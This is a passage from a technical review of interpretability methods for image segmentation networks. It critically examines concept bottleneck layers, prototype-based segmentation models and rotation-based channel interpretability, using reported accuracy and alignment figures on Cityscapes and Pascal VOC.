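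The clearest evidence that channels affect the concepts they are named after comes from image generators, where the effect is visible in the image. When Bau and colleagues removed 20 tree channels from a generator of church scenes, more than half of the tree pixels disappeared while the other objects remained. Activating door channels added doors to buildings, but not to trees or the sky.

### Why alignment does not establish use

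Suppose a layer has two identical wheel channels, $a$ and $b$, and the next layer computes $1 \cdot a + 0 \cdot b$. Both channels have the same IoU and contribute equally to AUiC, and no other comparison of activations with labels can tell them apart, even though removing $b$ would not change the next layer's output.

Ablation can also mislead. If the next layer takes the larger of $a$ and $b$, removing either one has no effect, although removing both deletes the wheel signal. Testing one channel at a time would then suggest that the network doesn't use the wheel signal. Removing a channel also deletes its weak activity outside the named concept, and the damage may come from that. The amount of damage also depends on the replacement value. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing channels at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero.

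Freiesleben argues that a channel represents a concept only if it is active on the concept and removing it takes away the concept's role in the prediction. He finds the second condition poorly supported, since removing one channel in the 2018 experiments lowered accuracy on the affected class by only about 8 per cent on average. He also suspects that a ResNet would still recognise airplanes without its 37 airplane channels. Zhou and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt his suspicion, because removing the ten most important channels for a scene lowered accuracy on it by more than 40 percentage points. But they chose those channels for their effect on the class and not by concept label, so the experiment does not settle whether he is right.

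Ablation also cannot show whether a network needed such channels in the first place. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) makes this point about class selectivity, because a trained network may depend on selective channels even if it could have learned to do equally well without them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe testing this more directly by penalising class selectivity during training. The networks did not need class selectivity, and in some cases it made them worse. This result does not mean that channels aligned with parts or materials would also reduce accuracy, because a channel can match a concept perfectly and still have low class selectivity, as the wheel example shows.

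## Adding a bottleneck of concept channels to a segmentation network

Researchers can measure how aligned channels affect accuracy by routing a trained network's computation through them and measuring the change. Losch and colleagues did this for street scenes. They split a segmentation network in two, put a narrow layer of concept channels between the halves, and retrained the second half to work with that layer's output.

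Slightly earlier, Bucher, Herbin and Jurie (2018) used the term "semantic bottleneck" in *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks* for a point in an image-processing system where natural language expresses everything the system passes on about the image. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) applied a similar idea to classifiers, which computed their answers from predicted concepts alone but made about as many errors as ordinary classifiers. Segmentation requires more of a bottleneck because the concept channels must carry enough information at every location to separate 19 classes and trace their outlines.

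### The 2019 version

In 2019, Losch and colleagues started from a PSPNet that already segmented Cityscapes well. They could have trained a new network with an extra loss for the concepts, but that would have required careful balancing of the losses. Instead they worked in three steps:

1. Cut the trained network into an early part A and a late part B.
2. Keep A fixed and train linear detectors for 70 parts and materials on its output, for 5,000 steps.
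3. Insert the detectors between A and B, and retrain B for 10,000 steps while A and the detectors stay fixed.

They repeated this at six positions:

| Position of the bottleneck | Channels it replaces | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| After block 1 | 128 | 74.4 |
| After block 2 | 256 | 74.7 |
| After block 3 | 512 | 73.1 |
| After block 4 | 1,024 | 76.2 |
| After the pyramid module | 4,096 | 72.8 |
| Before the last layer | 512 | 65.1 |

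The fairest comparison is with the PSPNet that had the same 10,000 extra training steps but no bottleneck, which reached 76.2 mIoU. Compared with that network, the bottleneck after block 4 did not lower mIoU, and the other bottlenecks lowered it by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

Accuracy probably drops so much with the bottleneck before the last layer because hardly any of the network remains to adapt to the new channels. At the earlier positions, many non-linear layers can learn to make up for what the concepts leave out. This strengthens the objection of Marcos and colleagues that the decoder after a semantic bottleneck is hard to study. The position with the simplest decoder, where a person could most easily trace a class back to its concepts, was also by far the least accurate.

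Accuracy also depended on how many concepts the bottleneck contained. After the pyramid module, the results were:

| Concepts | Parts | Materials | Pixel accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 82.1 | 26.0 |
| 36 | 30 | 6 | 93.3 | 65.1 |
| 70 | 59 | 11 | 94.3 | 72.8 |
| 162 | 144 | 18 | 95.7 | 76.0 |
| 377 | 351 | 26 | 95.7 | 76.4 |

With all 377 concepts, the loss in accuracy disappears, so at this depth a layer trained on concept labels can be as accurate as an ordinary one. The loss comes from narrowing the layer to 70 channels or from the choice of those 70. The table cannot show which, because Losch and colleagues shortened the list by hand, keeping the concepts they considered most important. Many of the extra concepts, such as parts of furniture, hardly occur in street scenes, so what they represent probably does not explain the recovered accuracy.

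With six concepts, the network still labels 82 per cent of the pixels correctly, but its mIoU falls to 26. A few channels are evidently enough for the large classes, but the small ones disappear from the output.

### Where the layer goes and what gets retrained

The 2021 experiments use two networks, PSPNet and MS-OCRNet. Both build on ResNet-101, whose layers form a series of stages, and each stage consists of residual blocks that compute

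$$B(x) = F(x) + x.$$

The added $x$ means that a block's input also travels around the layers in $F$. Information could therefore bypass a bottleneck placed inside a block, so Losch and colleagues put theirs between two stages. If $f_1, \dots, f_L$ are the stages, the new network is

$$f_L \circ \dots \circ \hat{f}_{i+1} \circ f_{\text{SB}} \circ f_i \circ \dots \circ f_1,$$

where $f_{\text{SB}}$ is the bottleneck and the hat marks a stage whose first layer now accepts 70 incoming channels, for example, where it used to accept 1,024. Another way to connect the parts would be an extra layer that widens the output again. Losch and colleagues avoid this because the extra layer could make the network more powerful and so hide some of the bottleneck's cost.

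The experiments tested the bottleneck at an early position after stage 3 (512 channels), a middle one after stage 4 (1,024 channels) and a late one. The late position in PSPNet is after the pyramid module, which adds averages over larger areas of the image and outputs 4,096 channels. In MS-OCRNet, the late position is after stage 5 (2,048 channels). The stages before the bottleneck keep their original weights, and everything after it trains further on Cityscapes.

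Losch and colleagues trained both networks themselves for 200 epochs (passes through the training images). PSPNet reached an mIoU of 77.6, close to the official 78.4. MS-OCRNet reached 79.6, well below its best published result of 85.1, which came from a longer training procedure with additional images. They used the simpler procedure to keep the two networks comparable, so the experiments do not show how much accuracy the stronger version of MS-OCRNet would lose with a bottleneck.

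### Supervised bottlenecks: 70 channels with assigned concepts

In a supervised semantic bottleneck (SSB), every channel has an assigned concept before training starts. The layer is a 1×1 convolution, meaning that it looks at one location at a time and ignores the neighbours. If $x$ is the vector of incoming channel values at a location, the layer computes

$$z_{\text{parts}} = W_{\text{parts}}\,x + b_{\text{parts}}, \qquad z_{\text{materials}} = W_{\text{materials}}\,x + b_{\text{materials}}.$$

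The layer has one channel for each of the 59 parts and 11 materials, so when placed after stage 4 it has only 70 × 1,024 weights and 70 constants. Each concept channel is a weighted sum of existing channels, much like the combinations in Net2Vec. Such a layer can bring out a concept that the network already represents in a simple form, but it cannot build a complicated new detector.

The bottleneck also discards a great deal of information. If $x$ changes in a way that leaves all 70 sums the same, the later layers receive the same input. After stage 4, there are at least 1,024 − 70 = 954 independent directions in which $x$ can change this way. If accuracy does not fall much, either segmentation depended little on these directions or the later layers could recover the information from neighbouring locations.

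Training has two phases. The first trains only the bottleneck, for 5 epochs on Broden+, a newer dataset similar to Broden. Parts and materials each have their own softmax and loss, because one pixel can be both "car door" and "metal". Channels compete within each group, so training on a pixel labelled "car door" lowers the values of the other part channels at that pixel. The softmax is only used to compute the loss. The later layers receive the raw values $z$, because Losch and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when those layers received the softmax output.

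In the second phase, which lasts 60 epochs, the later stages learn to segment Cityscapes from the 70 channels. The bottleneck stays frozen so that the segmentation loss cannot shift a "wheel" channel towards some more useful feature. This resembles the sequential training in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, which learns the concepts before the final task. That paper also tested joint training, where a parameter sets the weight of the concept loss relative to the task loss. The drawback of freezing is that the detectors never train on Cityscapes. They learn "wheel" from Broden+ photographs, many of which show other surroundings, and then have to find wheels in images taken from a car driving through German cities.

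Losch and colleagues chose the 70 concepts by hand from 377, and the parts on the list belong to particular objects, with separate wheel channels for cars, vans, trucks, buses, bicycles and motorbikes. A channel can be active on bus wheels and inactive on truck wheels only if the layers before it have already largely distinguished buses from trucks. So although the list has no whole objects, some of the part labels include the output classes. Other classes, including sidewalk, fence, traffic light, traffic sign and terrain, have no part of their own, so the later layers have to identify them from materials, surroundings, or weak activity in channels named after something else.

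### Segmentation accuracy with supervised bottlenecks

The mIoU on the Cityscapes validation images was:

| Position | PSPNet | MS-OCRNet |
|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 77.6 | 79.6 |
| After stage 3 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| After stage 4 | 77.4 | 77.8 |
| After stage 5 | not tested | 77.3 |
| After the pyramid module | 74.7 | not tested |

PSPNet loses 0.2 points when 70 channels replace 1,024 after stage 4, which Losch and colleagues describe as full recovery. The other losses range from 1.2 to 2.9 points. Both networks lose the most accuracy when the bottleneck is in the late position. The middle position loses less than the early one in PSPNet but slightly more in MS-OCRNet.

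These losses are small, but the comparison is imprecise. The 2019 bottleneck after block 3 and the 2021 bottleneck after stage 3 contained the same number of parts and materials and replaced the same 512 channels of PSPNet. The later layers also trained for about equally long in both versions, since 10,000 steps with 16 images each amount to 54 epochs. Yet the 2019 version reached 73.1 and the 2021 version 76.4, even though the 2021 network had started 0.9 points lower. Details such as image crop size and how the detectors are trained can evidently matter more than the bottleneck.

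The 2021 paper also lacks the control used in 2019, an unaltered network whose later layers train for the same additional time. Extra training lowered the mIoU of the 2019 PSPNet by 2.3 points. If it did the same here, it would account for most of the losses in the table. If it instead raised the mIoU, the loss due to concepts would be larger than the table shows.

### Unsupervised bottlenecks: one active channel per location

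An SSB needs pixel labels for every concept, and someone has to guess which concepts the task requires. The unsupervised semantic bottleneck (USB) avoids both. Its training pushes the layer towards having a single active channel at each location, based on the idea that a channel is easier to identify if it represents something on its own. This procedure doesn't refer to human concepts, so any alignment with them has to emerge from the segmentation task.

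The layer is again a 1×1 convolution, now followed by a softmax with a temperature $T$. If the convolution gives channel $k$ the score $a_k$, the channel's output is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/T}}.$$

A low temperature exaggerates the differences between the scores. As $T$ approaches zero, the output approaches the argmax, which sets the highest-scoring channel to 1 and every other channel to 0. The argmax has no useful gradient, because a small change in the scores normally doesn't change which channel scores highest. Training therefore starts with a higher temperature and lowers it.

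Losch and colleagues lower the temperature from $T_0 = 1$ to $T_\tau = 0.01$ over $\tau$ training steps, with $\gamma = 10$ to make it fall fast:

$$T_t = T_\tau + (T_0 - T_\tau)\left(1 - \frac{t}{\tau}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

(The published formula has $T_0$ as its first term, which would make the temperature end at 1, so this is the version that fits the stated values.) For a location where three channels have the scores 2, 1 and 0, the outputs develop as follows:

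| Share of the schedule completed | Temperature | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 1.00 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 10 per cent | 0.36 | 0.94, 0.06, 0.00 |
| 20 per cent | 0.12 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| 100 per cent | 0.01 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |

The bottleneck and the later stages train together, so the later stages receive nearly one-hot outputs from the bottleneck for most of the schedule. After training, the argmax replaces the softmax.

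The fast schedule may also explain why many channels end up unused. The gradient of a channel's output with respect to its own score is $p_k(1-p_k)/T$, which is close to zero wherever one channel clearly wins. A channel that wins nowhere when the temperature drops therefore gets almost no gradient that could make it active again. Losch and colleagues count a channel as active if it wins at at least one location in the validation images. They note a similar loss of options in methods that use a softmax to choose between network designs.

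### Why the entropy penalty failed

Lowering the temperature was one of two methods that Losch and colleagues tried. The other kept $T$ at 1 and added a penalty on the entropy of the outputs, averaged over all $W \times H$ locations:

$$R = \frac{\lambda}{WH} \sum_{h,w} \Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

Entropy is zero when one channel has all the activity and highest when all channels are equally active, so in principle the penalty rewards the same one-hot outputs. Losch and colleagues tested whether either method had produced such outputs by replacing the softmax with the argmax in the trained PSPNets, without further training. If the small outputs that the argmax removes carried no information, the replacement should not affect segmentation. In the table, 4×50 means four parallel groups of 50 channels, each with its own softmax.

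| Position | Channels | Entropy penalty, softmax | Entropy penalty, argmax | Falling temperature, softmax | Falling temperature, argmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 3 | 2×50 | 73.0 | 0.1 | 73.6 | 71.7 |
| Stage 3 | 4×50 | 74.0 | 36.7 | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| Stage 4 | 2×10 | 75.7 | 32.9 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| Stage 4 | 2×50 | 76.0 | 25.8 | 75.8 | 75.5 |

With the entropy penalty, the best network's score falls from 74.0 to 36.7, and the worst network scores lower than one that labels every pixel "road". With the falling temperature, the score for the same 4×50 layer drops only from 74.7 to 73.3, and the networks with a bottleneck after stage 4 lose at most 0.3 points.

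The penalty can leave information in the minor channels. Suppose the outputs are (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) at one location and (0.90, 0.02, 0.08) at another. Each has an entropy of about 0.38 and adds less than 0.04 to the loss. The same channel is largest at both, but a later layer can multiply the small outputs by large weights and treat the two locations as different classes. If this reduces the segmentation loss by more than the penalty adds, training will favour it. The argmax turns both outputs into (1, 0, 0), which removes the difference the later layers relied on. A falling temperature prevents this reliance from developing, because it drives the small outputs towards zero during training, however useful they are.

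The comparison covers only one penalty weight. A larger $\lambda$, or one that grows during training, might have worked better, so the result is stronger evidence for the falling temperature than against entropy penalties in general. It also shows that a map of the winning channel in a softmax layer can look clean while the network depends on activity the map does not show.

### Accuracy and the number of active channels

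With the falling temperature and the argmax, the two networks gave these results:

| Position | Channels | PSPNet: active channels | PSPNet: mIoU | MS-OCRNet: active channels | MS-OCRNet: mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | | all | 77.6 | all | 79.6 |
| Stage 3 | 2×50 | 33 | 71.7 | 17 | 76.0 |
| Stage 3 | 4×50 | 60 | 73.3 | 48 | 77.4 |
| Stage 4 | 1×50 | 18 | 72.4 | 12 | 75.9 |
| Stage 4 | 2×10 | 16 | 75.0 | 11 | 77.5 |
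| Stage 4 | 2×50 | 14 | 75.5 | 20 | 77.3 |
| Late | 1×50 | 40 | 77.5 | 23 | 77.2 |
| Late | 2×10 | 19 | 75.4 | 17 | 77.4 |
| Late | 2×50 | 31 | 75.6 | 23 | 78.0 |

The best PSPNet reaches 77.5 with 40 active channels instead of 4,096, only 0.1 points below the original. The best MS-OCRNet reaches 78.0 with 23 instead of 2,048. Losch and colleagues conclude that around 20 channels are enough to retain full performance from stage 4 onwards. That is a little generous, since every network with 23 or fewer active channels scores at least 1.6 points below its original.

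These are still remarkable figures given how little a USB passes on. An SSB gives the later layers 70 numbers per location, each of which can take many values. A USB with one group of 50 channels gives them one of at most 50 codes. Parallel groups multiply the possibilities, because each group has its own winner:

| Channels | Possible codes per location |
|---|---|
| 1×50 | 50 |
| 2×10 | 100 |
| 2×50 | 2,500 |
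| 4×50 | 6,250,000 |

Twenty channels in two groups can distinguish more cases than 50 channels in one, which fits the higher accuracy of the 2×10 layers after stage 4. But the code is then no longer one-hot across the layer, so an observer has to read combinations of channels. Losch and colleagues varied the number of groups from one to four and the channels per group from 2 to 50 in PSPNet, with smaller batches, which lowered the original network's mIoU to 76.2. Three groups of 10 channels were the most efficient way to retain accuracy. Parallel groups helped most after stage 3, where one group of 50 reached an mIoU of 61.8 and three groups of 20 reached 68.7.

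In MS-OCRNet, the layers after the bottleneck must use the arrangement of codes around each location, as well as the code at that location, to determine its class. The 1×50 bottleneck after stage 4 has 12 active channels and therefore 12 codes. If the later layers determined each location's class from its code alone, they could produce at most 12 of the 19 classes. The other seven would have an IoU of zero, and the mIoU could not exceed 12/19, or 63%. The actual mIoU is 75.9%. The later layers might, for example, use outlines to separate several kinds of large vehicle that share a code. A person who reads the code at a single pixel therefore sees only part of what determines that pixel's class.

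### Alignment with Broden, Cityscapes and its parts

Losch and colleagues scored each type of bottleneck with AUiC, which averages how far each channel's best balanced IoU exceeds 0.5. On Broden, the original layers score below 0.05, and SSBs in the late positions reach about 0.2. An AUiC of 0.2 means the average channel has a plain IoU of at least 0.2 with its best concept at the fitted threshold. This is a clear improvement, but the channels are still far from each standing for one concept, even though each was trained on a named concept.

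The modest score is unsurprising given how the SSBs are trained. A weighted sum of existing channels may not be enough to isolate something like an eyebrow, and coarse maps represent such small concepts badly. The SSBs do somewhat better on the parts of street scenes. Losch and colleagues' *Semantic Bottleneck Layers* reports a rise in score from under 0.1 to over 0.3 for PSPNet, both after stage 4 and after the pyramid module.

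USBs do best on the 19 Cityscapes classes. Their AUiC is close to 0.6 after stage 4, compared with 0.05 for the original layers, and about 0.6 in the late positions, compared with 0.1. The improvement of up to six times reported in the 2021 paper's abstract matches the late positions, but the ratio at stage 4 is nearly twelve. These ratios depend heavily on how close to zero the original score is, so the scores themselves are more informative.

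The two types also differ in stability, which is about 0.94 for USBs and below 0.1 for SSBs. In the late positions, SSBs have the same stability as the original layers, so concept training there removed none of the weak activity outside the named concept.

Alignment is harder after stage 3, where only the SSBs improve on the original layers. The USBs also reduce accuracy the most at this depth in PSPNet. Losch and colleagues suggest that early layers may need distributed representations. MS-OCRNet's accuracy gives some reason to doubt this, since its 4×50 bottleneck after stage 3 reaches 77.4 while passing on only four active channels per location. The low alignment scores may instead come from the concept lists. Early layers mostly respond to simple features, and neither the Cityscapes classes nor their parts include edges or lines. A channel that marks vertical edges perfectly would count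 as unaligned on all three datasets.

Losch and colleagues changed their ranking of the two types between publications. In the abstract of the 2020 conference version, they stated that SSBs are the most inspectable and that USBs can match them. By 2021 they ranked USBs first. Neither ranking holds for every list of concepts, because SSBs lead on Broden and USBs lead on the output classes.

### Accuracy of the bottlenecks with high alignment

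The most accurate USBs are not the ones with published AUiC scores. For each position, Losch and colleagues chose one USB that they considered the best balance between accuracy and alignment, and they report AUiC only for these. Their mIoU, next to that of the SSBs, is:

| Position | PSPNet: SSB | PSPNet: scored USB | MS-OCRNet: SSB | MS-OCRNet: scored USB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 77.6 | 77.6 | 79.6 | 79.6 |
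| Stage 3 | 76.4 | 71.7 | 78.2 | 76.0 |
| Stage 4 | 77.4 | 72.4 | 77.8 | 75.9 |
| Late | 74.7 | 75.4 | 77.3 | 77.4 |

An AUiC of about 0.6 on the output classes therefore comes with a loss of 2.2 points in the late positions of both networks. After stage 4, the loss is 5.2 points in PSPNet and 3.7 in MS-OCRNet. The figures of 77.5 and 78.0 come from other USBs, whose alignment is unknown. These may be just as well aligned, but the published results do not show that one network has both the best accuracy and the best alignment.

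The SSBs do not have this problem, because there is only one per position. With an SSB after stage 4, PSPNet loses 0.2 points and improves its alignment on Broden. This is the best example of alignment with almost no loss of accuracy, although the alignment is modest.

### Classification at an earlier layer

The USBs' high scores on Cityscapes classes may simply mean that the segmentation task has moved to an earlier layer. Losch and colleagues chose parts and materials for the supervised bottleneck to avoid this, but a USB has no concept list to prevent it. A USB is trained only to segment 19 classes, and in most positions from stage 4 onwards it ends up with between 11 and 23 active channels. The simplest way for it to help the later layers is to give each class, or each group of similar classes, its own channel.

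The activation maps that Losch and colleagues show for MS-OCRNet look very much like this. After stage 5, four USB channels are active on roads, buildings, persons, and riders respectively, and a fifth is active on both bicycles and motorcycles. The maps after stage 4 already resemble the output classes, and those after stage 5 have the same content with sharper boundaries. The SSB after stage 5 instead separates the wheels of cars from those of bicycles, and people's legs from their torsos.

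A rough calculation supports this. If we applied AUiC to the network's own predictions, with one on-or-off channel per output class, each channel would contribute its plain IoU plus its background IoU minus 1. The background IoU is close to 1 for nearly every class, so the AUiC would be close to the network's mIoU, which is about 0.75 for the USB networks in the late positions. A USB with an AUiC of 0.6 is therefore about four fifths as well aligned with the classes as the finished segmentation.

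Such a layer shows what the network is about to predict, but much less of the evidence for it. If a pedestrian in a doorway has the code for "building", an observer can see the error early, but the USB does not show whether the network missed the legs or misjudged the surroundings. An SSB could at least show low activity in the leg and torso channels, if those channels are reliable.

The USB is still useful under this reading. The stages before it keep their original weights, and its winner is the highest of several weighted sums, so it shows that the original features after stage 4 already separate many of the classes in a simple way. The separate channels for persons and riders also show that the features after stage 5 already distinguish these two output classes. The classification is incomplete after stage 4, at least in MS-OCRNet, where 12 codes have to serve 19 classes. The later layers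 finish the classification there, after the layer that a person can inspect.

### How precise and how general the results are

All these results come from one task and one dataset, with two networks that share the design of their early layers. Losch and colleagues report each configuration once, without the spread over repeated training runs. After the pyramid module, a layer of 2×50 channels scores 75.6 and a layer of 1×50 scores 77.5, even though the larger layer could do everything the smaller one can by ignoring one of its groups. This gap may reflect variation between runs or difficulty in training the larger layer. If it is due to an unlucky run, differences of about two points are within the noise, including most of the losses attributed to the bottlenecks.

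The 2021 paper also doesn't report the segmentation accuracy of an equally narrow layer without concept labels or a softmax, though it does report the stability of such layers. Without that comparison, the accuracy lost by aligning 70 channels can't be separated from the accuracy lost by having only 70. Choosing the USBs with the best balance of accuracy and AUiC from several candidates also adds a bias, because it tends to make the reported combination look better than a new training run would.

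Inserting one bottleneck also leaves the rest of the network as hard to inspect as before. In his thesis, Losch describes preliminary tests with several bottlenecks in the same network, which lowered accuracy substantially for both SSBs and USBs. For SSBs, he suspects a mismatch between what the layers represent and the available labels, which lack simple features such as lines. For USBs, he attributes the drop to how little information a one-hot code carries. At the edge between a car and the road, for example, the code can represent only one of them, even though the location contains some of both. He suggests passing an uncertainty estimate to the later layers along with the code, to restore some of the information that the argmax removes.

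## Prototypes, rotations and sparse features in segmentation networks

A supervised bottleneck needs pixel labels for every concept, and an unsupervised one tends to reproduce the output classes. Researchers have tried to avoid both problems by comparing each location with patches from training images, rotating the channels of a trained network, or extracting sparse features from its activations. These methods train without concept labels, so someone still has to check whether the resulting features match concepts people can name.

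### Comparing locations with training patches

Sacha, Rymarczyk and colleagues (2023), in *ProtoSeg*, rebuilt DeepLabV2, a segmentation network based on ResNet-101, so that it classifies each location by its similarity to stored examples called prototypes. Each prototype is a vector of 64 numbers that belongs to one output class, and each class starts with ten of them. If $z$ is the feature vector at a location and $p_j$ a prototype, their similarity is

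$$g(z, p_j) = \log \frac{\|z-p_j\|^2 + 1}{\|z-p_j\|^2 + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. A squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a squared distance of 9 gives only 0.1. A linear layer turns the similarities into class scores, with initial weights of 1 for the class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others.

At first, training can move the prototypes anywhere. ProtoSeg then replaces each one with the feature vector of the nearest training patch, so a person can look at the patch it came from. On Pascal VOC, a dataset with 20 kinds of object and a background class, replacing the prototypes and retraining the last layer raised the mIoU from 68.24 to 72.00. After a third of the prototypes were removed, the mIoU was 72.05.

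Without a further constraint, the prototypes of one class tend to respond to the same region. Sacha and colleagues therefore add a diversity loss. For each prototype, a softmax turns its squared distances to all locations of the class in an image into a distribution $v_i$ over those locations. For a class with $l$ prototypes, the loss is

$$L_J = \frac{1}{\binom{l}{2}} \sum_{i<j} e^{-D_J(v_i, v_j)}, \qquad D_J(u,v) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(u\|v) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(v\|u).$$

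The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. If a car covers two locations, two identical distributions contribute 1 to the sum, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) contribute 0.17. The published softmax gives the most weight to the locations least similar to the prototype, but pushing these distributions apart still makes the prototypes differ.

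To measure the effect, Sacha and colleagues marked the top 5 per cent of each prototype's activations and computed the IoU between prototypes of the same class:

| Dataset | Diversity loss | Overlap between prototypes | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | No | 48.16 | 69.60 |
| Pascal VOC | Yes | 26.59 | 72.05 |
| Cityscapes | No | 57.99 | 61.60 |
| Cityscapes | Yes | 24.09 | 67.23 |

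Making the features more distinct improved accuracy here, probably because prototypes that all respond to the same region waste capacity.

### Prototypes at several scales

DeepLabV2 examines the surroundings of each location at four scales and adds up the results. Porta, Dalsasso and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Scale Grouped Prototypes for Interpretable Semantic Segmentation*, keep the four results separate. Their model, ScaleProtoSeg, learns three prototypes per class at each scale and then combines the 12 prototypes of a class into three groups. The activation of group $n$ is a weighted geometric mean of the similarities $g_m$:

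$$G_n = \prod_m g_m^{\,w_{nm}}, \qquad w_{nm} \geq 0, \quad \sum_m w_{nm} = 1.$$

This mean works roughly like a logical AND, so a group is highly active only where all its important prototypes are. With equal weights, similarities of 4 and 0.01 give a group activation of 0.2, whereas their ordinary average is about 2.

An entropy penalty on the weights keeps the groups small. On Cityscapes, it reduced the average group size from 5.8 to 3.4 prototypes and left the mIoU at 69.22. The three groups for "car" mainly cover the bottom, the top and the main body of the vehicle. Grouping lowered the mIoU by 0.4 to 0.8 points on the three main datasets.

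### The accuracy of prototype models

Porta and colleagues report the following mIoU on validation images:

| Dataset | DeepLabV2 | ProtoSeg | ScaleProtoSeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 77.69 | 71.98 | 71.80 |
| Cityscapes | 71.40 | 67.54 | 68.97 |
| ADE20K | 34.00 | 29.67 | 34.18 |
| COCO-Stuff | 39.7 | 32.97 | 34.50 |

The prototype figures, except ProtoSeg's on COCO-Stuff, are averages of three runs, with standard deviations below 0.4. The losses of almost six points on Pascal VOC and two to four on Cityscapes are therefore too large to be noise between runs. This is harder to establish for Losch and colleagues' results, which come from single runs.

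But prototypes may not cause the whole loss. On Pascal VOC and Cityscapes, the DeepLabV2 baseline started from weights trained on COCO, while the prototype models started from ImageNet weights. When Sacha and colleagues started ProtoSeg from COCO weights too, it reached 67.98 on Pascal VOC and 55.35 on Cityscapes, 9.7 and 16.1 points below the baseline. They give no result for DeepLabV2 with ImageNet weights, so the loss when both models start from those weights is unknown. They also left out DeepLab's conditional random field, a step that refines the output, and this may have given the baseline a further advantage.

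ScaleProtoSeg beat its baseline on ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes, but only by 0.18 points, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs. Porta and colleagues took the baseline figure from an earlier paper by another group. On COCO-Stuff, where they matched the baseline's training more closely, ScaleProtoSeg was 5.2 points behind. The ADE20K result is therefore weak evidence that a network can use prototypes without losing accuracy. Both ADE20K scores are also low by current standards. Fu and colleagues report that a single linear layer on frozen DINOv2 features reaches 49.5.

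Sacha and colleagues also tried prototypes in U-Net, a network often used for medical images. They trained it on 20 microscope images of fruit fly larvae and tested it on ten. The mIoU fell from 78.74 to 76.58, although the share of wrongly labelled pixels hardly changed.

### Why a prototype is not yet a named concept

Each prototype has a class and an example image patch, but the patch alone doesn't show which visual property the prototype represents. A patch from the front of a bus could represent a windscreen, glass in general, a horizontal edge or the upper part of any large vehicle. The feature vector may also depend on parts of the image outside the patch. Some of Sacha and colleagues' prototypes for "cat" and "person" are easy to name, such as nose, legs and torso, while others follow the outline of the animal or the boundary between a person and the background.

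Each prototype also belongs to a single class, so ProtoSeg can have one prototype for car wheels and another for bus wheels, but none for wheels in general. To check whether the network recognises wheels, a person would first have to find all the wheel prototypes.

Porta and colleagues compared the prototypes with part labels for 16 Pascal classes and 5 Cityscapes classes. Consistency measures how reliably a prototype falls on the same annotated part in different images, and stability measures how well its match with a part holds under small disturbances of the image. Higher scores are better for both. The last row counts the prototypes or groups that affect a class's score, including those assigned to other classes.

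| Measure | Pascal: ProtoSeg | Pascal: ScaleProtoSeg | Cityscapes: ProtoSeg | Cityscapes: ScaleProtoSeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 35.1 | 38.8 | 34.5 | 31.1 |
| Stability | 73.5 | 76.3 | 27.0 | 32.5 |
| Active features per class | 158 | 23 | 134 | 13 |

ScaleProtoSeg gives an observer far less to examine, but its prototypes do not match parts much better, and on Cityscapes they do so less consistently. Consistency scores between 31 and 39 out of 100 are a poor basis for naming prototypes after parts. The scores may be somewhat too low, because a prototype for something without a part label, such as an outline, cannot score well.

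### PiPS: rotating the last layer

In the AlexNet experiment, a random rotation destroyed most of the alignment between channels and concepts without changing the network's output. Adamczyk, Zapala and colleagues (2026), in *PiPS*, look for a rotation that makes channels easier to interpret. They work on the layer just before the final classifier and leave all earlier layers unchanged. If the row vector $x$ contains the channel values at one location, and $W$ contains the classifier's weights with one row per class, they compute

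$$z = xM, \qquad W' = WM.$$

Because $M$ is orthogonal, the two rotations cancel, as in the AlexNet experiment, and the class scores stay the same. PiPS keeps $M$ orthogonal during training by computing it as $M = \exp(A - A^T)$ and adjusting the unrestricted matrix $A$.

Adamczyk and colleagues report an mIoU of 85.70 on Pascal VOC for DeepLabV3, both before and after the rotation. They compare this with scores of about 72 for the two prototype models, but those models use DeepLabV2, whose baseline is 8.0 points lower than DeepLabV3's. Relative to their own baselines, ProtoSeg loses 5.7 points, ScaleProtoSeg loses 5.9 and PiPS loses none.

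Adamczyk and colleagues conclude that PiPS breaks the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The accuracy result follows from the algebra and would hold equally for a random rotation, so their conclusion depends on whether the new channels are meaningful.

PiPS chooses the rotation by making each channel's activation spatially compact. For channel $c$ in an image with $N$ locations, it computes

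$$p_{c,i} = \frac{e^{z_{c,i}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_{c,j}}}, \qquad H_c = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{c,i} \log p_{c,i}.$$

Training minimises the average entropy $H_c$, with more weight on channels with a high peak. On a map of 32×32 locations, the entropy is 6.9 for an even spread over all locations, 2.3 for an even spread over ten locations and almost zero for a single sharp peak. Every two epochs, PiPS also narrows the training set to the images on which each channel has its highest and most compact peaks, reducing the number from 100 to 5 images per channel over the course of training.

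PiPS explains a predicted segment by finding where in the segment a channel has its largest absolute value, then showing that patch next to the training patches with the best peaks for the same channel. For DeepLabV3 on Pascal VOC, the optimisation takes about an hour.

### Does compact activation imply a concept?

The entropy has no term that compares one image with another. A channel that peaks on a wheel in one photograph, a dog's ear in the next and the corner of a chair in a third has the same low entropy as a channel that always peaks on wheels. The objective does not require compact channels to be consistent across images, although they may be, because recurring things are useful for the network to represent.

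It also penalises large concepts. Suppose a channel is uniformly high on road and very low elsewhere, and road covers 350 of the 1,024 locations. The channel would contribute a perfect score to AUiC, but its entropy is 5.9, close to the 6.9 of a channel with no pattern. The rotation may therefore favour a channel that responds to one spot on the road over one that responds to the whole surface.

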